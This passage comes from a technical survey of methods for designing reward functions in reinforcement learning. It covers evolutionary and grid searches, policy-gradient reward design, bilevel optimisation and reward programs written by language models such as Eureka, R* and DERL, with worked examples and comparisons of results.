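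The drawback is a much larger search space. With four inputs to choose from and the four arithmetic operations, there are 81,920 ways to write a formula with four input positions, if inputs can repeat, and about 460 billion ways to write one with eight. Many of these formulas are equivalent, but which ones isn't known before the search.

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved reward functions for the world with food and water. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search. That search's table could already represent any reward based on these two inputs, so the gain came from using values between the grid points it tested.

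Also giving the program the agent's coordinates produced a slightly better reward. This larger search lagged behind the smaller one until about the tenth generation, then overtook it. Niekum also added two or four random numbers as irrelevant inputs, which slowed the search relatively little.

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) identifies three situations in which searching for a reward may be especially useful: when environments vary, when they change over time, and when agents have short lifetimes. W. Langdon's genetic programming bibliography describes the gains as statistically significant but apparently slight in unchanging worlds, and larger in changing worlds or when lifetimes are short.

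### When to give up the full grid

The number of trials the designer can run often determines the choice between a grid search and a heuristic search. AutoRL's budget of 1,000 agents would have covered a grid of five values for each of four weights, or 625 candidates. Dierkes and colleagues had a budget of 80 full training runs for a robot task with seven reward weights, too few to try even two values per weight, which would make 128 candidates. Two values for each of Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's 15 parameters would make 32,768 candidates.

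A heuristic search covers less of the weight space than a grid, but it is a good choice when a sufficiently fine grid would need too many trials and the designer mainly wants one good reward. With three or four weights and quick simulations, a grid can both find a good reward and show which of its parts matter.

To check whether the heuristic is helping, the designer can give random search the same number of trials and compare the results. Dierkes and colleagues included a control of this kind, in which DEHB tuned the learning settings while the reward weights were random. If the guided search does no better, the scores are not helping it find good weights, and the remaining trials are better used to retest the best-scoring weights or try different features.

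## Can knowledge of the agent replace trial and error?

The searches described so far treat the agent as a black box, using only the fitness measured for each set of weights. But a designer usually knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, and can calculate how a small change in each weight would change its behaviour and therefore its fitness. These slopes, one per weight, form the gradient of fitness. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction of the gradient.

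A black-box search can estimate a gradient by changing one weight at a time, but with k weights, each update then takes k + 1 noisy fitness estimates. If the gradient is calculated instead, every step of the agent's experience can provide information about all the weights at once.

The method works only where fitness has a slope. For an exact optimiser choosing among the five behaviours on the circle, the slope is zero at 30°, even though the agent switches to a better behaviour at 33.7°. If the agent instead chooses by softmax with τ = 1, its expected fitness rises from 3.90 at 30° to 3.97 at 31°, because it already picks the better behaviour some of the time and does so more often as the angle grows. Gradient methods therefore usually rely on an agent that acts with some randomness. With too little randomness, fitness is nearly flat again. At τ = 0.1 and an angle of 0°, for example, the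 agent picks the better behaviour with probability of about e⁻⁴⁰.

### Following the gradient within one lifetime

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD). The agent plans again at every step, and its planner turns reward weights into action probabilities, so the weights are in effect the parameters of the agent's policy. Standard policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to increase reward, can therefore adjust the reward weights to increase fitness.

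The agent has a model T that gives the probability of each next observation o′. It plans d steps ahead using

Q_d(o, a) = w·φ(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

with Q₀(o, a) = w·φ(o, a). At depth 0 it considers only the immediate reward, which the earlier planning experiment counted as depth 1. Features can depend on the agent's history, but the agent treats that history as fixed while it plans.

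The gradient of these planned values follows almost the same recursion:

∇Q_d(o, a) = φ(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*)

Here b* is the best action at o′ according to Q_{d−1}, and ∇Q₀(o, a) = φ(o, a). The recursion adds up the discounted features that the agent expects to encounter along its plan. These totals are the plan's feature expectations μ, and the plan's value is w·μ. Except where two plans tie, a tiny change in w leaves the plan unchanged, so the slope of the plan's value with respect to each weight is the total for that weight's feature. The program can calculate these totals while it plans, and the extra computation grows linearly with the number of weights.

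The agent then chooses by softmax, with π(a) proportional to exp(Q_d(o, a)/τ). The relative change in an action's probability is

∇π(a)/π(a) = (1/τ) [∇Q_d(o, a) − Σ_b π(b) ∇Q_d(o, b)]

A weight therefore affects an action's probability only if that action's plan contains more or less of the feature than the average plan. The average has to use the action probabilities π(b). The 2010 paper appears to print the sum without them, but Sorg includes them in his thesis. For example, a feature that is always 1 adds the same amount to every plan, so its weight can't affect behaviour, and the formula above gives it a slope of zero. Without π(b), the formula would subtract five times the correct amount for an agent with five actions, and the weight would drift.

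Fitness may arrive several steps after the choice that earned it. PGRD therefore keeps an eligibility trace z, a fading record of how much each weight encouraged the agent's recent actions. After every step it makes two updates:

z ← βz + ∇π(a)/π(a)

w ← w + α (r_F z − λw)

Here r_F is the fitness earned at that step, α is the learning rate, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. The parameter λ pulls the weights toward zero so that they don't grow without limit.

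Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right, and the planned total of a recency feature is 2.0 on the left and 0.5 on the right, for an average of 1.25. With τ = 0.01, going left adds (2.0 − 1.25)/0.01 = 75 to the trace for the recency weight. If β = 0.9 and a worm comes three steps later than the earliest it could have, about 55 of that 75 remains. With α = 0.0001 and λ = 0, the decision to go left then raises the recency weight by about 0.0055. If no worm comes, the weight does not change.

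### What the convergence theorem promises

Sorg and colleagues proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if λ is positive and α shrinks at a suitable rate. They settle where the estimated slope balances the pull toward zero. This is typically near a local optimum, where no small change helps, but a much better reward function may exist elsewhere. The estimated slope also has a small error because the trace gives older actions less weight, and this error shrinks as β approaches 1.

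The proof assumes a fixed model, a finite number of internal states, and a long-run fitness that does not depend on where the agent starts. The last condition rules out worlds where one mistake is irreversible. The theorem concerns the long-run average, so it gives no bound on how long the weights take to improve or how much fitness the agent loses meanwhile.

It does not strictly cover the experiments either. They used a constant α and set λ to zero, and in two of the four, the agent was still learning its model. Sorg also notes that recency features break the assumption of finitely many internal states, since the number of steps since the last visit can grow without bound.

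### Hundreds of features against four

The main experiments used the three corridors again, with a worm at one of the dead ends. The agent could see the worm, a tenth of its moves failed, and eating raised fitness at once. Food was never more than six steps away, so an agent with planning depth 6 did not need a better reward. Sorg and colleagues tested depths 0 to 6 over 5,000 steps, averaging results over 130 trials. They started each agent with the fitness-based reward and compared its results with those of an otherwise identical agent whose weights stayed fixed.

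In one version, the reward had a separate indicator feature for every pair of observation and action. Sorg puts their number at 324, so a grid with just two values per weight would hold about 10⁹⁷ candidates. With this table, agents at every depth approached the best possible rate of eating. Another of the paper's theorems explains why they could. Let C(o, a) be any set of scores that would make the agent behave well. The reward

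r(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max_b C(o′, b)

makes an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead arrive at exactly those scores, however wrong its model is. A similar construction works for limited depths. The table is thus flexible enough to undo the planner's mistakes. At depth 0, PGRD is identical to OLPOMDP, an ordinary policy-gradient method that Bartlett and Baxter published in 2000.

The other version had only four features: the fitness-based reward, a constant, the time since the agent's last visit to a location, and the time since it last took a given action there. At depths 3 to 5, agents with these features reached near-optimal performance sooner than those with the full table. At depths 0 to 2, their performance levelled off before it was near-optimal, and at depth 0 it was poor. A few good features speed up learning when the planner can use them, but they cannot make up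 for too little planning.

Sorg and colleagues then gave the agents a fixed, wrong model in which the corridors had no walls between them. With the full table, agents at every depth still reached optimal performance eventually, but learning took more than ten times as long. Deeper planning now slowed learning, and the depth-0 agent, which ignored the model, learned fastest. These agents started from tiny random weights because the fitness-based reward made them explore too poorly to learn anything useful.

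When the worm was hidden until the agent stood on it, the full table helped little because it could not depend on where the agent had been. The four features improved fitness at every depth, though only slightly at depth 0. Planning helped in this world only when combined with a better reward. With fixed weights, agents that planned did worse than agents that didn't, because their model predicted worms at all three dead ends.

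In the last test, Acrobot, the agent had a perfect model of the two-rod arm but too little computing time to plan a whole swing. The features were the fitness-based reward and, for each action, the arm's angles, its speeds and the height of its tip. Adapting the weights helped at both depth 0 and depth 6, and the depth-6 agent did best.

These experiments still involved trial and error. The researchers tuned α and β separately for each depth, trying six values of β and a range of α from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². The learning curves don't include this tuning, so the 5,000 steps cover only the search for good weights once α and β are set well.

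### Gradients through learning

A new weight changes a planning agent's behaviour immediately, but in a learning agent it changes an entry in a table, which may affect choices thousands of steps later. Dabney and Barto calculated the gradient through this whole chain of effects. Their agent used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each entry toward the value of what the agent's own policy would do next. After each lifetime, the program worked backward from the last step to the first, using the chain rule to calculate how a change in each reward would have altered the table, the action probabilities and a measure of fitness.

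Dabney and Barto needed 30 lifetimes in the boxes world, compared with millions for the grid. Agents with their reward quickly did well in some layouts but did poorly in others. Late in life, these agents ate at a lower average rate than agents with the grid's best reward, though they ate slightly more over their whole lifetimes.

Long chains of derivatives are numerically unstable. If the learning rate is 0.1, each later update to an entry keeps 90% of an earlier change, so only 0.5% is left after 50 updates. Other parts of the chain can amplify a change until it becomes extremely large. Dabney and Barto saw both problems, and also found more local optima as the tasks got harder. A lifetime in which the agent earned no fitness gave no gradient. In the hunger-and-thirst world, they followed each such lifetime with a random step that lowered rewards most where the agent had spent the most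 time.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, avoided the long chain by looking only one update ahead. Their agent was a neural network with parameters θ. At each iteration it updated θ to θ′ using the fitness-based reward plus a learned reward. The program then asked how a different learned reward would have changed θ′, and whether that change would have raised fitness. For a weighted sum of features, the answer for weight k is

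∂F/∂w_k = (∂F/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂w_k)

The vector ∂F/∂θ′ points toward parameters with higher fitness, and ∂θ′/∂w_k is the direction in which rewarding feature k pushes the parameters. The feature's weight rises if the dot product of the two is positive and falls if it is negative. Suppose a policy has two parameters and fitness improves in the direction (2, 1). A feature that pushes them along (1, 1) gives a dot product of 2 + 1 = 3, so its weight goes up. One that pushes along (1, −3) gives 2 − 3 = −1, so its weight goes down. The calculation leaves out any benefit that takes more than one update to appear, such as exploration that improves fitness only much later.

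Zheng and colleagues used a neural network for the learned reward instead of a weighted sum. They tested it on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps each. Agents trained on the game score plus the learned reward did better than agents trained on the score alone in every game, by more than 10% in nine. But for each game they plotted the best of up to 24 settings for the new method, while the ordinary agent had only one setting. If all 24 settings were equally good, the best would still look about two standard errors better by luck.

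Their other experiment is more convincing because it had no such tuning for each task. Five simulated bodies had to learn to move while receiving their usual reward only once every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward significantly improved performance for four of them and worsened it for the four-legged "ant". When the agent trained on the learned reward alone, it did about as well on three bodies as it had with both rewards, worse on one and better on one, so the learned reward evidently captured much of what the task required.

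### Bilevel reward learning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call this kind of problem bilevel optimisation, because one optimisation runs inside another. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a one-update gradient like Zheng and colleagues' for a learner with one parameter per state and action. For this learner, a weight matters through its effect on an action's advantage, which is how much better the action looks than the policy's average. With linear rewards, this is the same comparison of feature totals as in PGRD.

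Other work assumes that the agent trains until its parameters reach their best values, θ*, under the current reward. Let J(θ, w) be the agent's expected reward. Then

dθ*/dw = −H⁻¹ ∂²J/∂θ∂w

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of J with respect to every pair of parameters. For a policy with a million parameters, it has 10¹² entries. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) lists methods from 2023 and 2024 that need it. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does without the Hessian and includes reward shaping among its applications. The former also adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, which, like softmax, makes the best policy change smoothly with the weights.

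The most concrete recent result comes from a walking robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall with 29 joints, in 4,096 parallel simulations. An inner loop trained the walking policy while an outer loop adjusted a neural-network reward by gradient. The policy trained on this learned reward used about 12% less energy, as estimated from the forces at the joints, than one trained on the hand-designed reward. With no further training, it crossed the test terrain without falling in 90% of trials on the real robot. Lu and colleagues attribute the other 10% to hardware. They compared the two policies on energy but not on real-world falls, so the result doesn't show how much the learned reward contributed to the 90% success rate.

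Fitness in this system was a weighted sum of terms for speed, balance, smoothness and safety, with weights that people had tuned. Gradient search produced a reward that trained the agent to score well on this sum, but people still had to choose the weights. The outer loop also penalised the learned reward for ranking actions differently from the hand-designed reward. Quadrupling the initial penalty raised the score early in training from 47 to 104 but left the best score almost unchanged, at about 124. In this case, at least, staying close to the hand-designed reward mainly helped the agent early in training.

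Changing a reward during training can also leave the agent with value estimates and stored experience based on an older reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that existing theory gives little direct guidance on how reward changes interact with these estimates and experience.

### Valuing one behaviour under any weights

With a linear reward, a stored policy π is worth w·ψ(s, a) from any state and action, where ψ stands for its successor features, the feature totals counted from that point on. They satisfy

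ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′, π(s′))

This is the recursion PGRD uses for its gradient, except that it follows a fixed policy instead of taking the best planned action. An agent can learn ψ from experience without a model, using an update like Q-learning's with one table per feature.

In the fishing world with γ = 0.99, eating worms forever has feature totals of (0, 100, 0) for fish, worms and being famished. Eating a fish every 12 steps has totals of about (7.9, 0, 92.1). Under the fitness-based weights (1, 0.04, 0), fishing is worth about 7.9 and eating worms is worth 4. With a few multiplications, the designer can find that adding a penalty of 0.05 for being famished lowers the value of fishing to about 3.3, less than that of eating worms.

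An agent with several stored behaviours can also combine them by taking, in each state, the action with the highest w·ψ across all of them. The combined behaviour does at least as well under w as the best single one. This quickly approximates what an exact optimiser would do with new weights. However, ψ gives the fitness of a stored behaviour only if fitness is also a weighted sum of the features with the same discounting. A reward search for a bounded agent still has to run the agent.

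### Solving for weights that teach quickly

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) used linearity to solve for the weights directly. They assumed that the designer already knows the target policy π⁺ and wants a Q-learning agent to learn it quickly. Many reward functions make the same policy optimal, but an agent learns it much faster from some than from others. They drew about 10 million random reward functions for a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava square. Only 5,000 made the target policy optimal, and the agent's learning speed varied widely among those.

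Faster learning tended to go with a low "subjective discount". This is the lowest discount factor down to which the target policy remains optimal, so a low value means that the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead. Sowerby and colleagues therefore used a linear program, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It chooses w and a margin δ to

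maximise δ subject to w·ψ(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ w·ψ(s, a) + δ

for every state s and every other action a, with each weight between −1 and 1. The constraints must hold at both the real discount factor and a chosen lower one. Because ψ describes the target policy, it stays fixed while w varies, which keeps the constraints linear. If no positive δ exists, no weights on those features make the target action strictly best everywhere at both discount factors.

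| Reward | Each step | Goal | Lava | Correct preferences in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1 | −1 | 83,666 |
| Linear program | −0.0223 | 0.6119 | −1 | 88,364 |

The last column gives the number of steps at which the agent's preferred action matched the target policy, averaged over 100 runs. The new weights cut the number of mismatches by 29%. For a Q-learning agent that starts from zero, only the ratios between the weights matter, and scaling the goal weight back to 1 gives −0.036 per step and −1.63 for lava. So the main change was a stronger penalty for lava.

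Even with the linear program, the designer still has to try several values of the subjective discount, because learning was fastest at an intermediate value. The examples also show how easily handmade hints can slow learning. On a chain of 60 states with a goal at the end, the agent learned more slowly with a penalty of 1 for ordinary steps and 0.7 at evenly spaced subgoals than with no subgoals. Subgoal rewards from the linear program, which rose toward the goal, made it learn faster.

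### What the designer has to know

A black-box search needs only one fitness score for each lifetime. The other methods need more.

| Method | What the designer also needs |
|---|---|
| PGRD | The agent's model and planning rule, and the fitness earned at each step |
| Backpropagation through a lifetime | A record of every learning update, and a differentiable formula for fitness |
| Learned intrinsic rewards | The policy's parameters and update rule, and the fitness earned at each step |
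| Bilevel learning with a fully trained agent | Second derivatives of the agent's objective, or a way to avoid them |
| Successor features | Feature totals for each stored behaviour, and a fitness measure that is linear in the features |
| Linear program | The target policy and the environment's transition probabilities |

These requirements rule out some fitness measures. For example, if fitness is the smaller of an agent's total food and total water, it can't be split into amounts earned at each step. PGRD therefore can't use this measure without changes, though a black-box search can.

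Sometimes the designer cannot see inside the agent. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) estimates the agent's reward from its behaviour and calculates the gradient through a stand-in agent with that reward. But behaviour in one environment can fit both the true reward and that reward plus a potential-based term, and the extra term leads to wrong predictions once the environment's rules change. In a synthetic test where the true reward was zero everywhere, the method's estimate went to zero, while a baseline that estimated a single reward ended up with worse weights.

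*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the two nested loops but does not use the derivative. It evolves the weights using a score from validation environments that the agent did not train in. This takes more training runs than following a gradient, but the designer can replace the agent's learning algorithm without deriving a gradient for the new one.

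## Do language models that write reward code search a larger space?

Most of the searches so far tune the weights of features that a person has already chosen. A large language model can instead write the whole reward function as a short program, including the features. Such a program can calculate anything from the variables that the environment exposes, so the space includes every weighted sum the designer could have listed, along with many other functions. Genetic programming can search a similar space, but it changes formulas at random, while a language model mostly writes programs that resemble rewards people have written. In practice, the size of the space searched depends on which programs the model writes first and how it changes them later.

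### Eureka's loop

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) set out a loop that many later systems follow:

1. Give the language model a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward.
2. Sample 16 reward programs.
3. Train an agent under each program that runs, and measure its fitness.
4. Take the program with the highest fitness, and list the values of each of its terms at intervals during training.
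5. Show the model this program and the list, and ask for 16 new versions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until five rounds are complete.

The list in step 4 helps because fitness alone doesn't show why a reward failed. For example, a term that stays constant throughout training isn't guiding the agent. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the fitness scores, average performance on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

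Their example of a robot hand turning an object shows what the model can change. The first program summed two terms, exp(−20d), where d measures how far the object is from the goal orientation, and x, the distance from the fingertips to the object. The second term mistakenly rewarded the hand for staying away from the object. Later edits changed the 20 to 30, replaced x with exp(−10x), and added a penalty for spinning. The total became 0.5 times the first term plus 0.3 times the second minus 0.2 times the penalty.

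Only 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 are weights in the sense used so far. The 20 and the 30 are inside a feature, so changing them alters φ itself. The edit lowers the term from 0.14 to 0.05 at d = 0.1 but leaves it at 1 at d = 0, which no change of weight could do. The penalty is a new feature, but as written it is close to 1 just above a speed of 0.5 and almost zero at 1.5, so it barely discourages fast spinning. The loop selects programs by fitness, whether or not their terms do what their names suggest.

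Using GPT-4, Eureka matched or beat the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than 32 first drafts, so revision helped more than extra sampling.

### Setting weights on predefined terms

A few months earlier, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had given the language model a much smaller job. Their reward had the form

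r(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(eᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

where eᵢ is an error, such as the height of the robot's body minus a target height ψᵢ, and nᵢ turns the error into a penalty that is smallest at zero. People wrote the error terms. The language model set the weights wᵢ and the targets ψᵢ.

It first prompted the model to turn an instruction such as "sit down" into a fuller description of the movement, following a template. A second prompt turned that description into code that set the numbers. A planner then worked out the robot's movements in real time, so there was no agent to train, and a person could watch and type corrections. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a system in which the model called ready-made movement skills. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible. For instance,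 it could not express a reward that changes over time.

Ma and colleagues tested how this restriction affects performance. They gave Language to Rewards terms taken from the expert-written rewards where possible, and sampled 16 rewards from it. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on complex ones, even when they counted only Eureka's first 16 candidates. The freedom to write new terms therefore helped even before Eureka revised any rewards.

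### Separating the terms from the numbers

A language model may suggest a sensible term but give it a weight of 3 when 0.3 would work better. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* identifies numerical optimisation as a weakness of searches that rely on a language model alone. It uses the model to choose the terms and Bayesian optimisation to set their weights.

R*, which Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, makes a similar division. To search over terms, it keeps a population of rewards built from separate modules. The language model revises some of them, and for a quarter of each batch the program simply copies a term from one stored reward into another. To fit the numbers, the model writes several "critics", programs that compare two short stretches of behaviour. R* keeps the comparisons on which the critics' votes give a confident answer, then adjusts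 the reward's numbers to make those answers likely under

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

where r(A) is the total reward for stretch A. For a weighted sum, the difference in brackets is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Suppose A has 2 more of φ₁ than B and 1 less of φ₂. With w = (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives A a probability of 0.62. If the critics chose A, the fit raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by half as much.

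*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) describes an earlier system that also let a language model propose the reward, then corrected the reward's parameters where rankings disagreed.

Fitting the weights this way saves training runs, but like any preference method it may miss the weights that teach an agent best. R* limits this risk by still training agents on its candidate rewards and ranking those rewards by fitness. Li and colleagues report that it beat strong baselines and human-designed rewards on a range of robot control tasks.

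### Six systems under the same conditions

Such reports are hard to compare, because each system used its own tasks, language model and training budget. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* put 14 methods into one framework, BIRD, in which a researcher can change one design choice and keep the rest fixed. The study compared six of them:

| Method | How it chooses what to revise |
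|---|---|
| Eureka | Takes the best reward of the last round |
| R* | Recombines terms and refits the numbers |
| REvolve | Breeds rewards in several separate populations |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of revisions |
| CARD | Revises a single reward, screening each version before training |
| RDA | Takes the reward whose agent a vision-language model rates highest on video |

The comparison used 21 simulated robot tasks from four collections. Every method tested eight candidates in each of five rounds, except CARD, which trained far fewer agents. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

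REvolve, from Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), did best in every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA led. Apart from REvolve, no method consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. The shared conditions may have limited some methods. Eureka and REvolve normally test 16 candidates per round, and REvolve had 3 populations instead of its usual 13. The study also used only one language model, and a weaker one might benefit more from an elaborate search.

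The researchers also switched on 30 design choices, one at a time or in small linked groups, in each of Eureka, RDA and CARD where the choices applied. They used nine tasks with five seeds each, and divided each change in score by the baseline's standard deviation on that task. Only four choices clearly helped. These were testing the checkpoint that earned the most under the candidate reward, ranking candidates by task success, summarising the feedback, and showing the model four turns of the search's history.

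None of the four enlarges the space of rewards. The first two improve how the search scores a candidate, and the other two change what the model reads before it writes the next one. Adding the environment's source code, tips on reward design or a population of 16 survivors did not clearly help. Neither did feedback on individual terms, although similar feedback mattered a lot in Eureka's own tests. This may be because a newer language model needs less help, or because the tasks differ. With only nine tasks, the study could also have missed modest effects. And if 30 choices were all useless, about one would still look clearly helpful by chance.

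Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations of simple choices on four tasks. The combination they settled on, ERA-U, raised the success rate on those tasks by 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32). A variant, ERA-S, ranks candidates by task success where the benchmark reports it, and otherwise by the benchmark's own reward. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers left out the tasks used in development. These rankings reflect only benchmark scores, and human raters found some high-scoring behaviour unnatural.

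### Do later rounds change the reward much?

All six methods gained less and less from additional rounds. The researchers think this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, so later rounds mainly tune coefficients. As further evidence, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reference reward, whose code the language model never saw.

Their measure, EPIC distance, first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then finds the correlation ρ between them over a sample of steps and converts it to

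√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 between two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and about 0.71 between two uncorrelated rewards. The sample came from an agent that already performed the task well.

On the ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks, Eureka, RDA and CARD wrote rewards at an average distance of about 0.2 from the human-written reference rewards, equivalent to a correlation of 0.92. A fourth method, built for the racing game Gran Turismo, averaged about 0.3, and random rewards averaged 0.65. The language model's rewards resembled the human-written ones from the first round. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. On four other control tasks, the rewards from two methods moved further from the reference, those from a third stayed at about the same distance, and only CARD's moved closer.

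Distance from the reference reward did not predict the score either. The rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on the other tasks. This fits the theory of optimal rewards.

These results are weaker evidence that later rounds only tune coefficients. A complete redesign would probably have changed the distance from the reference more, but two successive rewards could each be 0.2 from the reference and still be up to 0.4 from each other. Measuring the distance between successive rewards would be a more direct test. The sample also leaves out the situations a clumsy beginner gets into, where a change to the reward may matter most.

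### First drafts or revisions?

If later rounds mostly make small changes, sampling more first drafts might work better. The same study tested this by running Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with 16 candidates per run, divided in ways that ranged from one round of 16, which uses no feedback, to 16 rounds of one. The division made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single round did worst and more rounds helped. Feedback was useful mainly on tasks that first drafts did not already solve. Performance on pushing an object fell with more rounds, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

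With 80 candidates, revision showed no clear advantage. A single round of 80 first drafts had a success rate 0.01 higher than five rounds of 16 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.02). On three of the hardest tasks, the single round's success rate was 0.04 higher, but the interval included zero (−0.02 to 0.10). On these tasks, a large enough set of first drafts usually contained a reward as good as any that revision produced.

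### Training the model that proposes rewards

In Eureka, the language model never changes and learns from earlier trials only through its prompt. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DERL, a system that also trains the model that proposes rewards. The paper first appeared in December 2025 as *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Despite the original title, the method does not differentiate through the agent's learning.

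DERL uses a small language model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to propose reward formulas. Each formula combines a few fixed features using numbers and arithmetic. The proposer usually writes eight formulas per round, and DERL uses each one to train a separate agent, which is also a language model. DERL scores these agents on validation tasks, subtracts the average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. It then updates the proposer so that formulas with above-average scores become more likely.

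Two of the test environments were text-based worlds, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for school science. The four features were task success and the average quality of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of its attempt. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
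|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four features | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR (hand-designed) | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one reward | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, new reward each round | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

A single DERL reward did only slightly better than the hand-designed one on familiar tasks, but its lead was larger on new types of task. Changing the reward between rounds more than doubled success on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, but almost none of that gain carried over to new types.

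In mathematics, the features were a correct answer, the required format, numbered steps, and the correct answer appearing anywhere in the text. For agents trained on two sets of problems, averaging the features raised accuracy on the easier set, GSM8K, from 82.6% to 86.5%, but lowered it on the harder set, MATH, from 58.8% to 55.8%. One DERL reward raised accuracy on both sets, to 87.0% on GSM8K and 60.2% on MATH.

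Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer matters by giving three proposers 56 trials each on GSM8K with a smaller agent. The best reward from the trained proposer led to 79.2% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a prompted GPT-4o and 76.5% for random search. Random search meant sampling valid formulas from the untrained proposer, not drawing random weights for a plain sum.

The formulas themselves suggest that a search over the weights of a plain sum would have been a useful further comparison. In the first round of one ALFWorld run, three of eight formulas scored zero. By the fourth round, all eight were weighted sums or mild products, and the lowest score was 0.824. The proposer wrote one formula three times in that round:

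g₁ + 0.5(g₂ + 0.5(g₃ + 0.5(g₄ + 0.5)))

Here g₁ to g₄ are the four features. Multiplied out, this is a weighted sum with w = (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) plus a constant of 0.0625. Neither the constant nor the overall scale has any effect, because DERL's agents learn from rewards rescaled within each group of attempts. That leaves three numbers to search, few enough for CMA-ES or even a coarse grid. The three copies scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879, so luck alone can produce differences of about 0.02. The proposer improved in this run mostly because it stopped writing formulas that failed.

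### Giving the model different roles

*R²E*, by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), keeps the language model fixed but varies its instructions. The model first writes 16 unrestricted drafts, and from then on the system stores the five best rewards found so far. The model then works in three roles. As Explorer, it sees two stored rewards and writes new terms that depart from them. As Guardian, it takes the best reward and smooths or rescales its terms without changing their purpose. As Evolver, it combines parts of two stored rewards and adjusts the result.

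Explorer, which attempts new terms, falls from 12 candidates in the second round to none in the fifth, while Guardian and Evolver each rise from 2 to 8. The 80 candidates in the whole search comprise 16 free drafts, 24 attempts at new terms, 20 refinements and 20 combinations.

Chang and colleagues tested R²E on 14 simulated robot tasks, with Qwen3-Max writing the rewards for every automated method. They report that R²E had the best average result on every task. For six of the tasks, they scaled the results so that training with a sparse reward for success scores 0 and training with the expert-written reward scores 1. On this scale, R²E averaged 2.49, RF-Agent 2.15 and Eureka 1.46. More than half of R²E's average comes from one cabinet-opening task, on which the expert reward did badly. Without that task, the averages are 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13.

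On a task with a robot hand, the Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9 and varied widely, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8 and varied little. But a search that only refined earlier drafts would have failed on a two-handed lifting task, where every first draft scored zero. The Explorer found terms that worked, and the Guardian then produced a large improvement. Splitting the candidates almost equally between the roles in every round lowered scores on all four tasks tested. On a task where two robot hands uncap a pen, for example, the success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.73.

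R²E also gained more from revision than Eureka did in the Meta-World experiment. On the pen-cap task, 40 candidates over five rounds reached a success rate of 0.75, while 48 candidates over three rounds reached 0.65. The first drafts were poor, so later rounds had more to improve.

### Mostly features first, then weights

The systems differ in how much of the reward they leave to the language model.

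| System | Who or what chooses the features | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | People, except for target values | The language model |
| Eureka | The language model | The language model |
| R* | The language model, plus copying between rewards | A fit to the critics' preferences |
| DERL | People, though the proposer can multiply or divide them | The trained proposer |
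| R²E | The language model, mainly in early rounds | The language model, mainly in later rounds |

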